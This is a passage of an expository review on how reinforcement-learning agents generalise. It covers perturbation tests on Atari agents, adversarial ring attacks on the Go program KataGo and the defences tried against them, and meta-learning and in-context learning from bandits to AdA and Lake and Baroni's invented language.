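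Both theorems assume an agent that is already adaptable. Neither establishes that ordinary training will produce one, how many examples that would take, or whether gradual changes to a network's weights would ever lead to the right model when an easier shortcut is available. An observer can extract the model from the agent's choices, but it might be scattered across the weights in a form that nobody could recognise by inspecting the network. A real robot rarely receives a description of what has changed, so it must first notice the change, which requires memory or further learning that the 2024 theorem doesn't cover.

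The performance requirement is also much stricter than a good average. An agent can score 98 per cent on its training distribution and still have enormous regret when it shifts to conditions that were rare or absent in training. The CoinRun agents did extremely well on average as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level, but this success is no evidence that they had learned what the coin was for.

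## Small changes that break game-playing policies

An agent trained on the video game Pong, where the only moving objects are a ball and two paddles, can learn to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the Atari version, the computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents used the opponent's paddle to position their own. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played much worse, although the ball was still visible.

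An engineer inspecting these agents could easily have missed this. One common tool, the importance map, highlights the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output. For Pong agents, it highlights the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to play sensibly. Finding out which object an agent depends on requires a perturbation test, which changes one feature of a familiar task, leaves the others alone, and measures the effect on performance.

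Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran perturbation tests on many Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so they edited the console's memory during play. This memory holds the positions, speeds and colours of the objects on the screen. In Pong, one memory cell stores the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving towards the agent. While the speed is positive, their program keeps resetting the opponent to its previous height, so the opponent freezes after each return and moves again only when the ball comes back.

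In Pong, a frozen opponent should be no harder to beat than a moving one, and the ball still moves as it did in training. A match ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. An agent trained with DQN, the method that in 2015 first enabled deep networks to learn many Atari games, scored 19 on the ordinary game and −15 against the frozen opponent. An agent that presses buttons at random scores about −21.

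### Testing on easier games

Some earlier tests of Atari agents used more complicated versions of the games, so a lower score might only have meant that the new version was harder. Blüml and colleagues looked instead for changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They count a change as a simplification if people score at least as well after it, so added difficulty can't explain a drop in an agent's score.

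In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious trained a deep-learning agent on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall of bricks. When they altered the game, for example by moving the paddle slightly higher, the agent played worse. The researchers' own system, Schema Networks, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, handled the changes much better.

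Blüml and colleagues' HackAtari collection contains more than 200 variations of 33 games. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts, and one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts. In Space Invaders, variations move the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice. Other variations only change a colour.

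The team tested six methods that learn from the pixels on the screen: DQN, three methods based on it, and two of a different type, PPO and IMPALA. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the ordinary game, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The agents had no practice on the altered games, and their weights stayed fixed during the tests. The team also tested agents that work with objects. Some see a picture with everything except the objects masked out, and others receive a list of the objects and their positions.

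To compare games with very different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and calculate the relative change:

change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] ÷ |original − random on original|

In the ordinary Pong game, the DQN agent scores 39.6 points more than random play. Against a frozen opponent, its margin over random play falls by 86 per cent, to 5.6 points.

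For the human comparison, the team recruited people aged 18 to 73 through Prolific, a website for online studies, and assigned each to one of 15 games. The players practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the team recorded their scores, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. Each earned £7, plus up to £3 for high scores. Blüml and colleagues say they kept 128 of the 160 people who finished, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. They also give the number of participants as 134, without explaining the difference. Both figures work out to only about eight or nine players per game.

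### Who coped with the changes

People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, but fell slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. All the pixel-based agents scored severely lower on most of the games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

The table below lists average scores for nine of the games in the study by Blüml and colleagues. Each cell gives the score on the ordinary game, followed by the score on the altered one.

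| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: player turns red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
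| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Bank Heist: two extra police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The clearest failures came from colour changes. Making the boxer red doesn't change the rules of Boxing, but it reduced three nearly perfect agents to the level of random play. Like the colour of the robot's red blocks, the boxer's colour had never varied in training.

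The Kangaroo agents failed for another reason. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents had learned to fight enemies rather than rescue the joey. Punching monkeys earns points, and with the monkeys gone, the agents had learned nothing else to do. This resembles the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, except that the game directly rewarded what the Kangaroo agents had learned.

In Freeway, an agent that has learned to wait for a nearby car to pass may wait forever if the car never moves. That would explain DQN's score of zero, but the results evidently also depend on how the cars are stopped. In a second version of the stopped traffic, PPO improved from 31 to 39, while IMPALA, which had no trouble with the first version, fell from 33 to 11. So neither agent can be said to cope with stopped cars in general.

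Agents that work with objects lost less performance. SCoBots, which pick their actions with decision trees, lost only about 20 per cent across all the variations. New colours hardly affected agents that saw masked pictures. In the flying game River Raid, one of these agents scored 7,948 points with the usual colours and 7,638 with different ones, while PPO fell from 16,186 to 368. The same type of agent still won comfortably against the frozen Pong opponent, with a score of 12. But most changes to the rules still caused large losses, and the masked agents scored nothing in Kangaroo without the monkeys. The object detector also has to be adapted to each game, which gives these agents prior knowledge that the pixel-based agents lacked. The masked agents trained for only 40 million frames, so it is hard to compare them exactly with the rest.

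### What the comparison with people leaves open

The people in the study could learn while they played, unlike the agents. Each agent received only the last four frames it had sampled, or about a quarter of a second of play, so it could lose to the frozen Pong opponent a hundred times with no way to detect that something had changed. People had 15 minutes to notice. They also played the altered version last, after almost half an hour on the original, so some of their improvement may come from practice. The instruction page for Freeway also told players that the cars had stopped.

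This objection is weak for Pong. The ball behaves as before, so a policy that followed it would need no further learning. The collapse is therefore good evidence that the agents relied on something else. The objection is stronger for Kangaroo, where an agent that had learned to score by punching monkeys would have to find another source of points.

People also bring prior knowledge to a video game. They have seen ladders, keys and spikes before, and they expect things that look alike to behave alike. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues changed a simple platform game so that players couldn't use this knowledge, for instance by disguising the objects, and people took much longer to finish it. Part of the human advantage in HackAtari may therefore come from a lifetime of experience with objects, which a network trained on only one Atari game lacks. The agents still fail, but this difference in experience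 makes it harder to attribute their failures to the learning method alone.

Another difficulty is that many of the people played badly even before the games were altered. In Boxing they scored −3, slightly below random play, and then −1 with the red boxer. By the formula, this is an improvement of about 53 per cent, but it is hardly evidence that anyone adapted. In Pong, people improved from −15 to −12, so they still lost heavily and did only slightly better than the broken DQN agent. IMPALA did far better than they did on the same altered game, and on the altered Breakout it scored 76 to their 10. Whether agents or people cope better therefore depends on whether coping is measured against their own earlier scores or by how well they play.

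The size of the human gains is also uncertain, because so few people played each game that the margins of error for the two versions often overlap. In Asterix, people scored 15 times as much on the altered version, but random play also scored about nine times as much, so the altered version apparently just awards more points. The gain is clearer in Kangaroo, where the lowest plausible average on the altered version is twice the highest plausible average on the original. In Ms. Pac-Man, people's performance fell by 37 per cent in the new maze, so by the team's own criterion the change was not a simplification. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had memorised a safe route through the first maze. If they had memorised a route, people overfit too, though less than DQN, whose performance fell by 90 per cent.

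IMPALA's average score across about 30 variations of 17 games was still superhuman, which complicates the paper's title. "Superhuman" here means better than professional game testers, who are far better than the people in the study but played only the original games. The average also includes scores of zero in Kangaroo, Frostbite and Bank Heist. Still, it is hard to call an agent with that average simply broken. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's training procedure may explain its robustness, though they didn't test this. They also define "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind, so the title is a narrower claim than it sounds.

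For the 15 variations in the human study, the team picked changes on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to hold up. Agents handled many of the other changes well: PPO scored 391 on ordinary Breakout and 413 when all the bricks turned red. The figure of 10 games out of 15 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a small change will break an agent. The results do show, in several games and with several training methods, that a change of colour can reduce a policy to random play even after weeks of practice.

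It remains unclear how much of the human advantage comes from better policies learned on the original game, how much from priors, and how much from quick learning on the altered game. People's scores in their first few seconds on the altered version would help separate these explanations, as would giving the agents 15 minutes of further training.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Atari agents may fail because nobody trained them to handle varied opponents or situations. Go is a harder test of the claim that learned behaviour is brittle. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself and plays far better than any human. One might expect so much competition to have exposed and removed any serious weakness.

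In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. It generally plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. It couldn't see KataGo's weights, but when it searched ahead it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

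The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game under scoring rules that favoured the adversary. The researchers added a hand-written rule against early passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played. They then repeated the training against the repaired program.

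The second adversary exploits a much deeper problem by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until just before the end, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players.

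KataGo lost less often when it searched more positions per move, but it still lost most games. It lost 82 per cent of 50 games when searching a million positions per move, and 72 per cent when searching ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. This casts doubt on the hope that a network which fails when it answers directly will succeed once it can search. KataGo's search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges rings, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture itself.

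The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats every professional, but it loses to human amateurs. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it evidently learned to exploit a weakness in that one opponent.

People can exploit the weakness as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer assistance against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won more than 90 per cent of his games. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Although the adversary loses to amateurs, it won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 4 per cent against ELF OpenGo without retraining.

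Wang and colleagues also examined the network's internal signals by comparing pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring closed in one and open in the other. A few signals at the network's 26th layer differed strongly between the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. This narrows down where the error arises, but it doesn't explain why the network evaluates a closed ring so badly.

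### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by adding the missing examples to its training data. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary failed to win any of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary still used rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move.

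Two years after the first attack, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own remedy, extended to more than twice as much practice on ring positions. A newly trained adversary won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used no ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevents KataGo from taking a stone back. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against the version of December 2023 at 512 positions per move, though it did worse against deeper search.

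For the next defence, the team alternately trained KataGo against the adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The ninth adversary, which KataGo had not yet been trained against, won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The team also trained a new adversary without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. Using less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computation, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The repeated training therefore provided some protection, at least when the attack used little computation and KataGo searched many positions per move.

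The remaining defence tested a theory about the cause. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, because their filters are small, learn to judge whether a group is safe from local patterns, and that this fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch to the level of top professionals. A new ring adversary still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The researchers now suspect self-play, in which the opponent shares the program's weakness and so never exploits it.

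The adversaries' rings differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. People find them all about equally easy to handle and can explain the defence to a novice in a few words. The defended networks learned to handle each kind of ring they trained on, then failed on the next. This fits Marcus's complaint that extra examples repair particular failures without producing the general rule. It doesn't settle the question, though, because each defence increased the computation needed to attack. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough attacks, and that the main obstacle is the computation needed to find them.

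### Accidents and deliberate searches

HackAtari tests for failures that could happen by accident, for example if somebody adjusted the screen and a boxer turned red. The Go experiments exploit a weakness, the ring, that somebody had to search for. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness before the adversary did.

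Suppose a policy fails in one out of every 10,000 ordinary games. A test of 1,000 such games would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, and a casual user might never encounter it. But an opponent who knows how to produce the position that causes the failure can use it in every game. A low average failure rate therefore does not rule out poor worst-case performance.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares random changes with targeted ones in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, fill dishes with the soup and serve it. During training, the counters and pots were always empty at the start. For the tests, the researchers made up to three small changes, such as leaving a stray onion or dish on a counter. All of these situations could arise in normal play, and the researchers assumed that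 the objects wouldn't directly get in the cooks' way. To choose the targeted changes, they used the agent's own network to calculate which ones would most disturb its usual actions.

Random changes alone were enough to remove most of the agents' scores. In six kitchens, agents that had practised only with copies of themselves kept between 4 and 26 per cent of their usual score after random changes, and between 1 and 12 per cent after changes chosen by a search. In the kitchen called Cross, the average score fell from 400 to 36 with random changes and to 5 with searched ones. The study has no human scores, so we can't tell from it how much a stray onion would affect a person's performance.

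Training on altered kitchens helped with both problems. Wang and Liu first taught the agents to act in the altered kitchens much as they had in the empty ones, so that they would earn some reward there, then continued ordinary training on a mixture of kitchens. The agents then kept between 51 and 72 per cent of their score after random changes and between 28 and 53 per cent after calculated ones. They also scored higher in the unaltered kitchens. Varied training reduced accidental failures a good deal, but a deliberate search could still find arrangements in which the agents did badly.

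The Overcooked result is more worrying for kitchen robots, which will always find objects in unexpected places but face nobody trying to defeat them. KataGo's record shows that good average performance is little assurance for a system whose opponents gain by beating it. But a weakness found by deliberate search is poor evidence that a system will fail in ordinary use, and KataGo is still an excellent player against anyone who doesn't know how to exploit that weakness.

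It is also hard to say how people would fare against such a search. The adversary learned by playing a vast number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and nobody can do that to a human professional. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably become suspicious of rings after a game or two. KataGo's weights don't change while it plays, so it can lose to the same trick as easily in the hundredth game as in the first. One defence that Tseng and colleagues propose for future work is a program that keeps updating itself while its opponents search for its weaknesses.

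## Adapting within a task while the network stays fixed

Even with fixed weights, a program like KataGo could learn from its defeats if it kept earlier games in memory. A pocket calculator's circuits never change either, but its response to "+ 5" depends on the running total in its memory.

In a recurrent network, the running total is a list of numbers called the hidden state. The network recalculates this list at every step from the previous values and the newest input. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead keeps a stretch of recent inputs, called its context, and draws on them at each step using a calculation called attention. Both designs make in-context adaptation possible.

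Memory helps a network adapt only if the network has a rule for using it. A robot that finds a door locked needs a rule such as "try the other door next time", and its weights must contain that rule before the task begins. Meta-learning puts such rules into the weights by training the network on many tasks where they improve performance.

### How training produces a learner

Two groups published nearly the same recipe in the same month: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) in *RL²* and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the reward from one attempt at one task. Both groups instead raised the total reward from all attempts at a task, averaged over many tasks:

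J(θ) = average, over tasks drawn from D, of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here θ stands for the weights and D for the training distribution, which is now a distribution of whole tasks. The rewards r₁ to r_T run from the first step of the first attempt to the last step of the last attempt at the same task. The network chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened since the task began. (Duan and colleagues also give later rewards slightly less weight.)

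Training repeats one cycle. The program draws a random task, such as a maze containing a target, and clears the network's memory. The network then makes several attempts at the same maze, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. At each step it receives its current view, its previous action, the reward that followed and, in Duan and colleagues' version, a signal if an attempt has just ended. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. To test the network, the researchers freeze the weights and present tasks it has never seen.

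The network learns to explore without being programmed to. The target is in a different place in each maze, so no fixed route scores well, and searching in the first attempt improves the score in later ones, which count towards the same total. Duan and colleagues describe the result as a fast learning algorithm inside the network, encoded in its weights by a slow one.

### A bandit with two arms

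The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a two-armed bandit, a task named after the slot machine, in which the player pulls one of two arms at each step. One arm gives a point with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and a coin toss before each task decides which is which. Wang and colleagues used these odds in the easiest of their bandit experiments.

A policy without memory averages 0.5 points a pull whichever arm it prefers, since its favourite is the good arm in only half of the tasks:

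0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A policy with memory also averages 0.5 on its first pull. On the second, it should repeat the arm if it paid and switch if it didn't. In both cases it now has the good arm with probability 0.9, so it can expect

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The average stays at 0.82 on the third pull, because the first two outcomes either agree or cancel out. It reaches about 0.88 on the fourth and then rises slowly towards 0.9. The weights contain the rule "repeat what paid", which applies to every bandit of this kind, and the memory holds the facts about this particular one.

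Trained networks do learn such rules. In another of their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the two arms independent, random reward probabilities and trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 bandits of 100 pulls each. With its weights frozen, the network beat two standard algorithms hand-designed for this problem but did worse than the mathematically optimal method. When the researchers removed the previous reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance.

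Duan and colleagues found that the advantage depended on the length of the task. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, their network averaged 6.7 points, against 6.6 for an approximation of the optimal method and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it scored 439, against 464 for the approximation. The same network caught up when it was trained to imitate the approximation, so it evidently had enough memory for the long task, but the slow training algorithm had not found the best way to use it.

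A network can also learn to give up reward for information. In a five-pull game devised by Wang and colleagues, one of ten arms gives 5 points and the others give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1 point, but the exact amount identifies the best arm. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and the best arm on the four remaining pulls, averaging about 20.6 points. Trying the ten arms one by one, and staying with the best if it turns up, would average 11.

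They also adapted an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow carried out with monkeys in 1949. In the test, the network repeatedly chose between two pictures that had never appeared in training. The pictures kept changing sides, but the same one earned a reward throughout the task. The first choice had to be a guess, but a successful network chose the rewarded picture every time after that. Only 43 per cent of training runs with the best settings produced a network this good.

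### When the arms swap

The network learns a way of adapting that suits the family of tasks it trained on. In some of Wang and colleagues' bandits, the two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a failure on one arm suggested that the other was more likely to give a reward. Networks trained on these linked bandits did better on linked bandits than networks trained on independent arms, but worse on bandits with independent arms.

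*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes meta-training as giving the network a prior over tasks. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that, if training succeeds completely, the network acts like an ideal statistician who knows how often each kind of task occurs and updates that knowledge correctly after every outcome. Such a statistician's choices are easy to calculate for the bandit with odds of 0.9 and 0.1.

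Call the arms A and B. A payment from A is nine times as likely if A is the good arm, because 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. So is a failure of B. Each outcome of either kind multiplies the odds on A by 9, and each opposite outcome divides them by 9. The odds on A are therefore

9^(outcomes favouring A − outcomes favouring B)

If A is the good arm, then after 20 pulls about 18 outcomes favour A and 2 favour B. With that lead of 16, the odds that A is the good arm are about 1.9 quadrillion to one.

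Suppose the arms swap after the 20th pull, which never happened in training. An outcome now favours B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1, so A's lead of 16 shrinks by an average of 0.8 a pull and takes 20 more pulls to disappear. After ten of these pulls, most of them failures, A still leads by about 8, and the learner puts the odds at 43 million to one in favour of the wrong arm. Over the 20 pulls it earns about 2 points, while pulling B would have earned 18. Psychologists call this perseveration, continuing a behaviour after it is no longer rewarded, and test for it in animals with similar swaps. The delay grows with experience, so a learner that had been right for 500 pulls would need about 500 more to stop favouring the wrong arm.

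The learner reasons correctly from its training, where the good arm stayed good until the end of the task and a run of failures could only be bad luck. A real network only approximates this ideal learner and might forget old outcomes sooner, which would hurt it in training but help when the good arm changes partway through a task.

A different training distribution would prevent the problem. Say that the arms had a 5 per cent chance of swapping before each pull. If *p* is the probability, after the latest outcome, that A is the good arm, the ideal estimate for the next pull is

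0.95 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

However long arm A has been giving rewards, this estimate never rises above about 94 per cent. One failure lowers it to 64 per cent and a second to 20 per cent, so the learner changes arms after two failures in a row. Its weights are fixed, as are those of the learner that needed 20 pulls.

Wang and colleagues tested networks on bandit tasks in which the reward probabilities changed either often or rarely. The networks received no indication of which type they were playing, but they gave recent outcomes more weight when changes were frequent. They also did better than a standard learning rule with the best fixed setting.

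But an engineer has to anticipate the possible changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) lists several besides a change in what earns reward: actions may have new effects, buttons may change places, and sensors may report something different. Each change makes a different part of the remembered evidence out of date, and an old memory may become useful again when earlier conditions return. Run and Ding point out that the usual tests, on new tasks or with longer histories, can't show whether a system copes with a change mid-task. They want researchers to measure how fast it recovers after one.

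### AdA and its human competitors

A bandit player needs to remember very little. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) applied the same method to simulated three-dimensional worlds. Their agent, AdA, has a first-person camera view and can lift, carry and push objects. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of production rules. For example, a rule may replace two particular objects with something else when they touch. AdA can read the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden.

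The team estimates that shapes, colours, goals and rules can combine into more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its initial state, but AdA keeps its memory of earlier attempts.

In one of the test tasks, AdA needs a black cube that does not exist at the start. Combining one pair of objects produces the cube and combining another destroys the ingredients, but both rules are hidden from AdA. In its early attempts, it tries combinations and either solves the task or reaches a dead end. Once it has found the right pair, it collects the two objects more and more directly. When given eight attempts, AdA does nearly as well on the last as a copy trained further on the test tasks.

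AdA's score improved with further attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. A version trained on a mix of one-player and two-player tasks improved on almost 90 per cent of its test tasks. Two copies playing together learned to divide the work, although the reward never specifically encouraged this.

To compare AdA with people, the team designed 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first completed 23 practice tasks. People can't forget a task on demand, so each player saw each task only once, with a fixed number of attempts between one and eight. Both AdA and the players improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as they did. The players reported a delay in the controls, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing rates of improvement is safer than comparing scores.

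"Human timescale" describes only the time spent on the new task. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of continuous play even if each step is a single video frame. Meta-learning moves the slow part of learning to an earlier stage. In Chollet's terms, that training counts as experience, and so do the players' years of practice at handling objects.

AdA's failures match gaps in its training. In a task called Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another. People could do this but AdA couldn't, and the team notes that such situations are extremely rare in the training worlds. Human demonstrations helped AdA a great deal on some tasks, but couldn't make up for the gaps in its training tasks. AdA succeeded on another task where people failed, probably because the task required very precise control.

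The team also retrained AdA with parts of the method changed, to see which parts mattered. They trained each version only once because results had varied little between runs.

- Memory: A plain recurrent network could not adapt to these tasks. Adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. Lengthening the transformer's memory from about 600 to 4,200 steps raised scores further, even on tasks that would have fitted into a shorter memory.
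- Size: Versions with 6 million to 265 million weights in the transformer did better the larger they were, and the gain was greatest when they had many attempts. The largest one did badly without initial guidance from a smaller trained agent.
- Task variety: A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for the larger network, which apparently overfitted the small pool. Simple worlds also limited what a larger network could gain.
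- Choice of tasks: Selecting tasks at the edge of AdA's current ability worked much better than drawing them at random, since most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach it anything.

How well an agent adapts within a task also depends on its training distribution. AdA trained with up to six attempts at each task, and it stopped improving after about 13. When the team trained it with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour. The longer memory did not help without the extra attempts in training. But AdA could still learn in one situation that its training had not contained. When another agent took control for the first attempt, AdA used what it had observed to do better in the remaining ones.

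### Successors to AdA

AdA's worlds all come from one generator, so later projects have tried to cover several kinds of environment at once. *Vintix II* (2026) reports training a transformer on recordings of more than 700 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, with another 46 tasks reserved for testing. The model adapts to unseen tasks much better than earlier systems of its type. Its predecessor was good at its training tasks but limited on new ones, so the variety of the training tasks may partly explain the improvement, though the designers also changed the training method.

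*METTA* (2026) covers a stricter case, in which the test included whole families of tasks that were missing from training. The tasks came from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The system's success rate on this test was up to about 40 percentage points higher than those of rival methods. The researchers also inspected the system's internal summaries of its experience so far in each task. The summaries of new tasks lay close to those of related training tasks, which the researchers interpret as generalisation beyond memorisation. But a network that simply treated each new task as the most similar old one would presumably show much the same pattern.

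### In-context learning in language models

A language model can learn a task from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a few made-up words with their translations, it can translate a sentence that uses them, but it doesn't retain the words after the conversation ends. This works by the same mechanism as the bandit player's adaptation. The weights stay fixed, and the model uses the earlier text as memory, as it learned to do during training.

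Training to predict the next word favours this ability, even though nobody set out to teach it. A document may contain a table of cities and their rivers, or a story whose characters have invented names. A model predicts the next row or sentence better if it has worked out the pattern from the text so far. Each document is in effect a small task, with accurate prediction in place of reward. The main difference from AdA is that nobody designed the collection of tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a given prompt poses a new one.

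Lampinen argues in *Flexibility in Neural Network Models* that earlier networks were inflexible because people trained them narrowly. On this view, networks, like schoolchildren, need practice to become flexible, and varied tasks and large amounts of text provide that practice. He concedes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on far more text than any person could read.

### Selecting a procedure or composing one

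Run and Ding put the disputed question this way: when does such a model merely condition its output on the examples, and when does its calculation amount to inference, optimisation or learning? One camp thinks that training stores a large number of procedures and the prompt only selects among them. The prediction is then a weighted average:

prediction = Σ P(procedure *k* given the context) × prediction of procedure *k*

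The bandit player fits this description exactly. It has two procedures, "A is good" and "B is good", and the outcomes shift the weight between them. After a swap, the correct description is "A was good and now B is", which it doesn't have, so it keeps choosing between two wrong ones. If language models work like this, they should do well on any task that resembles a stored one and fail on others, no matter how clear the examples in the prompt are. Chollet takes this view when he describes a trained network as a database that retrieves and blends stored patterns.

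The other camp thinks that a network can learn parts of procedures and how to combine them, and so carry out a whole procedure that it never needed in training. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) cites an experiment by Laskin and colleagues as evidence that networks do more than memorise. Their network improved during new bandit tasks in which the best arms were the opposite of those in training, so it could not have been recalling which arms were best. It could still have memorised a procedure, because it had trained on records of another algorithm learning to play bandits and may simply have applied that algorithm to the new arms.

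A better test would require combinations the network could not have stored. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) built such a test from an invented language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued 35 years earlier that neural networks lack systematicity, which lets anyone who understands "skip" and "jump backwards" also understand "skip backwards".

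In the invented language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words act as functions. "Fep" repeats the preceding circle three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" alternates the circles on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. The 25 people included in the analysis saw 14 examples and then had to work out ten new instructions. They gave exactly the right answer in 80.7 per cent of cases, and in 72.5 per cent of cases where the right answer was longer than any in the examples.

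Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 small tasks. Each task had its own randomly generated language, with new word meanings and new functions, so memorising meanings was useless. The network had to work them out from the examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the language that people had learned, which they had kept out of its training. The network from the best of ten training runs got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answers. When it chose answers at random in proportion to their probability, it was right in 82.4 per cent of cases, and in 77.8 per cent of the longer ones, close to the human figures.

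The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. Its training data included simulated human errors at roughly the observed rates, which weakens these mistakes as evidence of a human-like mind. But the network also applied newly introduced functions to newly introduced words, in combinations that the examples didn't contain, so its accuracy is hard to explain as selection from a list of complete answers.

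The same study tested the method on SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one part, "jump" appears only on its own in training, and the test uses it in longer commands. A transformer with standard training got 99.27 per cent of these wrong. When Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of network on versions in which the words kept exchanging meanings, it got 0.22 per cent wrong. The network's design was therefore not the main obstacle, which counts against Marcus's demand for built-in symbolic rules.

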